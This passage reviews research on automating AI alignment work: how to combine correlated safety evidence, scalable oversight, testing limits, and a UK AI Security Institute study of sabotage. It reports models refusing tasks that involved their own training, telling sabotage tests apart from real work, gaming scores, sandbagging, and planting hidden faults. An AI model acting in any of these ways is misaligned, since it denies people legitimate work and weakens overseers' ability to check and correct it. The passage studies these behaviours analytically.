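The ten papers may contain no mistakes. Each could state the 10% doubt and therefore report a 55% chance that a scheming model would pass its test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). But a reader who multiplies the ten figures gets 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, and concludes that the probability of scheming is 0.06%. This is still about 40 times too low, because the reader has treated one shared doubt as ten separate ones.

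Agents can easily run many more studies of the same kind, but these would hardly help. Another thousand passes would lower the probability only from 2.46% to 2.44%. A single pass on a test that doesn't depend on the shared assumption, and that also catches half of all scheming models, would lower it to 1.2%.

To choose that study, people have to know which assumption the others share. This is easy if ten papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, and much harder if they share a habit of thought that came from the agents' training. Groups of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The connections can change suddenly, for instance if a new model has an ability that many earlier studies assumed models lacked.

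Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine. But if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

### Training agents for work nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents reliable on these tasks. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that has to design experiments to test whether a model is honest might first learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. And if people can't judge the experiments it designs, they can't tell whether the skill carried over.

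Weak-to-strong methods might make it possible to delegate fuzzier work, but they face the same difficulty. Success on many varied tasks with known answers would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the next task is similar enough to those tasks for the methods to work.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for instance, two models argue about a claim until they have narrowed the dispute to a question small enough for a person to decide. This helps if the small questions are easier than the original one, but some still require judgement. The person might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave apply to a new and more capable one.

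Existing methods of this kind also don't deal well with shared doubts. Debate breaks a claim into logical steps that people can easily put back together, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies. Specialists in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have proposed mapping these dependencies with Bayesian belief networks. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but a network can only include the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

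They also propose experiments in which the right answer is known, but not to the judges. Non-experts could use an oversight method to judge work that normally only experts can judge, and researchers could compare their verdicts with the experts'. Agents could try to continue finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, much as Kirgis and colleagues had them do. One team could have agents hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them.

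Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, which would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. People would then have much less to review. Several of these proposals would give a research loop something to optimise, so agents could help find out how far they can be trusted.

### Metrics, experiments and arguments

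In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research more finely, by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a metric shows whether a change helped. In ordinary empirical science, people have to judge an experiment's design and what its results mean, but they can run further experiments when they disagree. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and experts often disagree for decades.

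A new theory doesn't count as conceptual in this sense if people can test it before they have to rely on it. Einstein's relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but experiments could check its predictions.

The cases in the earlier sections fit this division roughly as follows.

| Task | How people can evaluate it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a small model's training code | Metric | Whether the gains hold for larger models |
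| Writing attack algorithms | Metric | Whether a defence that survives them is safe |
| Searching for misuse detectors | Metric | Which errors matter most and how attackers will adapt |
| Training a strong model on weak labels | Metric | Whether two small models resemble people supervising a more capable system |
| Reducing the ten alignment failures | Metric | Whether the benchmarks measure the failures that matter |
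| The two open questions of Kirgis and colleagues | Empirical science | Whether the experiments answer the question |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy | Partly conceptual argument | Whether all the evidence together is sufficient |

Attack algorithms are the easiest of these to delegate, because a successful attack proves that the algorithm works. Work meant to show that a problem is absent requires more trust. For example, a model that passes every deception benchmark may still lie in situations the benchmarks don't cover.

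The two open questions show that being able to evaluate research isn't enough to delegate it. Experts could tell that the agents' papers were poor, as Carlsmith's view of empirical science implies, but the agents still couldn't write good ones. Expert reviews are also too slow and expensive to score every attempt in a loop that makes hundreds of them.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating empirical science and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology. He proposes automating this research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. He tentatively thinks people can build an automated researcher at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances that they have no way to test.

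He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. People have much less evidence that an AI system was trying to do so, so they must examine its work more carefully. Tools for looking inside models, and experiments on how models behave in new situations, might eventually provide that evidence.

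Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly a conceptual argument. They differ mainly over the research that feeds into it. Carlsmith compares much of this research to physics or biology, where people routinely draw sound conclusions from imperfect measurements. Bowkis and colleagues stress that biologists can usually test a conclusion on the thing they care about, while alignment researchers may have to rely on weaker models and indirect measures until after deployment. Carlsmith's comparison fits work such as reducing sycophancy in a chat model, while the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues applies to work such as predicting whether a much more capable model would resist its developers.

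### What testing leaves to prove

*Automation collapse*, a post published by the end of 2024, argues that judging agents' safety methods only by testing the models they produce saves less work than it seems to. Under this approach, people would let agents invent whatever methods they like and would not evaluate the agents' reasoning.

The post compares this plan with two others. In one, people design the overall safety method and AI systems fill in details, for example by describing what each part of a neural network does. In the other, AI systems design the method, and people check the algorithm and the reasoning behind it as well as the test results.

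Suppose an agent designs a training method, and every model trained with it passes the tests. People still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They could work out why the agent's method should produce safe models, but then they are checking its reasoning. Or they could argue that the whole setup, including the agent, its working environment and the tests, would catch any unsafe model. That setup is then a safety method that people designed, with the agent filling in the details. Either way, the plan to rely on tests has become one of the other two.

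Benchmarks and Petri audits were enough to evaluate the agents' methods on the small open models that Chen and colleagues used. A company that wanted to use one of these methods on its most capable model would need a reason to believe that the audits could detect dangerous behaviour in that model, whether an agent or a person had invented the method.

Developers might answer that a test stays trustworthy as long as agents don't optimise against it too hard, but according to the post, they would then have to explain why the limit on optimisation is strict enough. The post recommends writing down the full argument for safety before such a programme starts, because the research may also speed up the development of more dangerous models.

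The post also recommends looking for a less automated version. For instance, a developer might want an agent to invent situations that tempt a misaligned model to misbehave. A simpler design would train one model to rewrite conversations until another misbehaves. People could analyse this design more easily, keep it in a tighter sandbox and perhaps run it with a weaker model. According to a reply in the discussion below the post, a simpler version may not always exist, and the idea is hard to test because nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people could recognise correct automated safety work.

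One reader put the main argument more generally, saying that people can learn about a process by studying its design or by observing what it produces, but either way they need an argument that connects the evidence to safety. Another reader asked why the plan in which people check the AI's reasoning doesn't fail too. The question is a good one, because people who accept an AI-written argument also need grounds to think they would have noticed if it were wrong. Reading the argument gives them more evidence than test results alone, but they still need judgement.

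If an agent tries enough paraphrases of a harmless prompt, it may find one that makes a model misbehave. That is a real jailbreak, but it is weak evidence that the model intends harm. People therefore have to interpret failed tests as well as passed ones, at least when they want to know why a model misbehaved.

*Automation collapse* is more convincing about how much work delegation saves than about whether people should delegate. Agents can greatly reduce the work of finding a method, but showing that the method is safe still takes about as much work as before. Wen and colleagues would largely agree, and the dispute is over how much of the work of showing safety people can reduce to scores.

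### Agents that hold back or sabotage

An agent might also do bad research on purpose. It could withhold its best ideas (sandbagging) or plant errors that make a future model harder to control.

*Investigating models for misalignment*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three Anthropic models for sabotage. In a simulation, each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks meant to change the behaviour or autonomy of future models. The researchers found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training.

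All three models date from 2025. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September and Opus 4.5 in November, so the results predate Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which most of the agents in the safety studies above used.

The institute also checked whether the models could tell they were being tested. When it ran ordinary coding tasks through the simulation, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from real use. But when asked, they could still distinguish the sabotage tests from ordinary work, based on the tasks themselves. The institute acknowledges that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of success.

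A clean result also can't rule out rare sabotage. If a model commits none in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 cases in 10,000 tasks. This limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in real work as in the tests.

Teams of agents may need to be tested as teams. Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Wen and colleagues used teams, as did Chen and colleagues, so testing a model alone may not show how it would behave in loops like theirs.

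A reliable score offers some protection even against an agent that nobody trusts. If the agent withholds its best ideas, the score stays low and the researchers mainly lose time, although they may wrongly conclude that the problem is hard. Planted errors are more dangerous, because an agent could propose a training method that raises every benchmark score but also gives the model a fault that no benchmark covers. Carlsmith would consider using AI systems that may be scheming only as a temporary measure and only for research that people can check very thoroughly, mainly to learn how to rule out scheming in later systems. He thinks that anyone in this position should first look for a different plan.

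### Whether safety research can keep pace

Anthropic presents automated alignment research as a way for safety work to keep up while AI increasingly builds itself. But the same agents speed up capability research too, and may well speed it up more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers can usually measure what they want directly, so they soon learn whether a change has worked. Alignment researchers have to interpret indirect signs, which takes time.

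A simple formula shows why the slow part matters so much. If agents can do a share s of the work and do it a times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

If agents are ten times as fast as people and can do 95% of the work, the whole job goes about seven times as fast. If they can do only 60%, it goes just over twice as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would make it only 2.5 times as fast. If capability research is like the first case and alignment research like the second, automation will speed up both but leave alignment further behind.

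Leike thinks taste takes up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time, which suggests that alignment might be closer to the first case. But that share could grow if people have to spend more time judging agents' work than they spent judging their own. If judgement rises from 5% to 10% of the original working time in the first case, the speed-up falls from about seven times to about five times.

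Evaluation problems slow capability research as well. Carlsmith notes that agents game their scores on the kinds of coding tasks that capability researchers want to automate, so companies have a strong incentive to find remedies, which alignment researchers could also use. But he worries that the remedies may come too late if capability research speeds up first.

There is little evidence on how the two speeds compare. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Its graphs are "fake" in that they show impressions, not data. In *Dynamical models of AI governability*, EleutherAI offers a proof-of-concept mathematical model of what it calls the oversight race, and says it knows of no earlier quantitative treatment.

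The pace also depends on what companies and governments decide. A company can give safety research more staff and computing power, and it can slow down its capability research. Carlsmith considers slowing down extremely important even if alignment research is successfully automated, because the agents would still need time to do the work.
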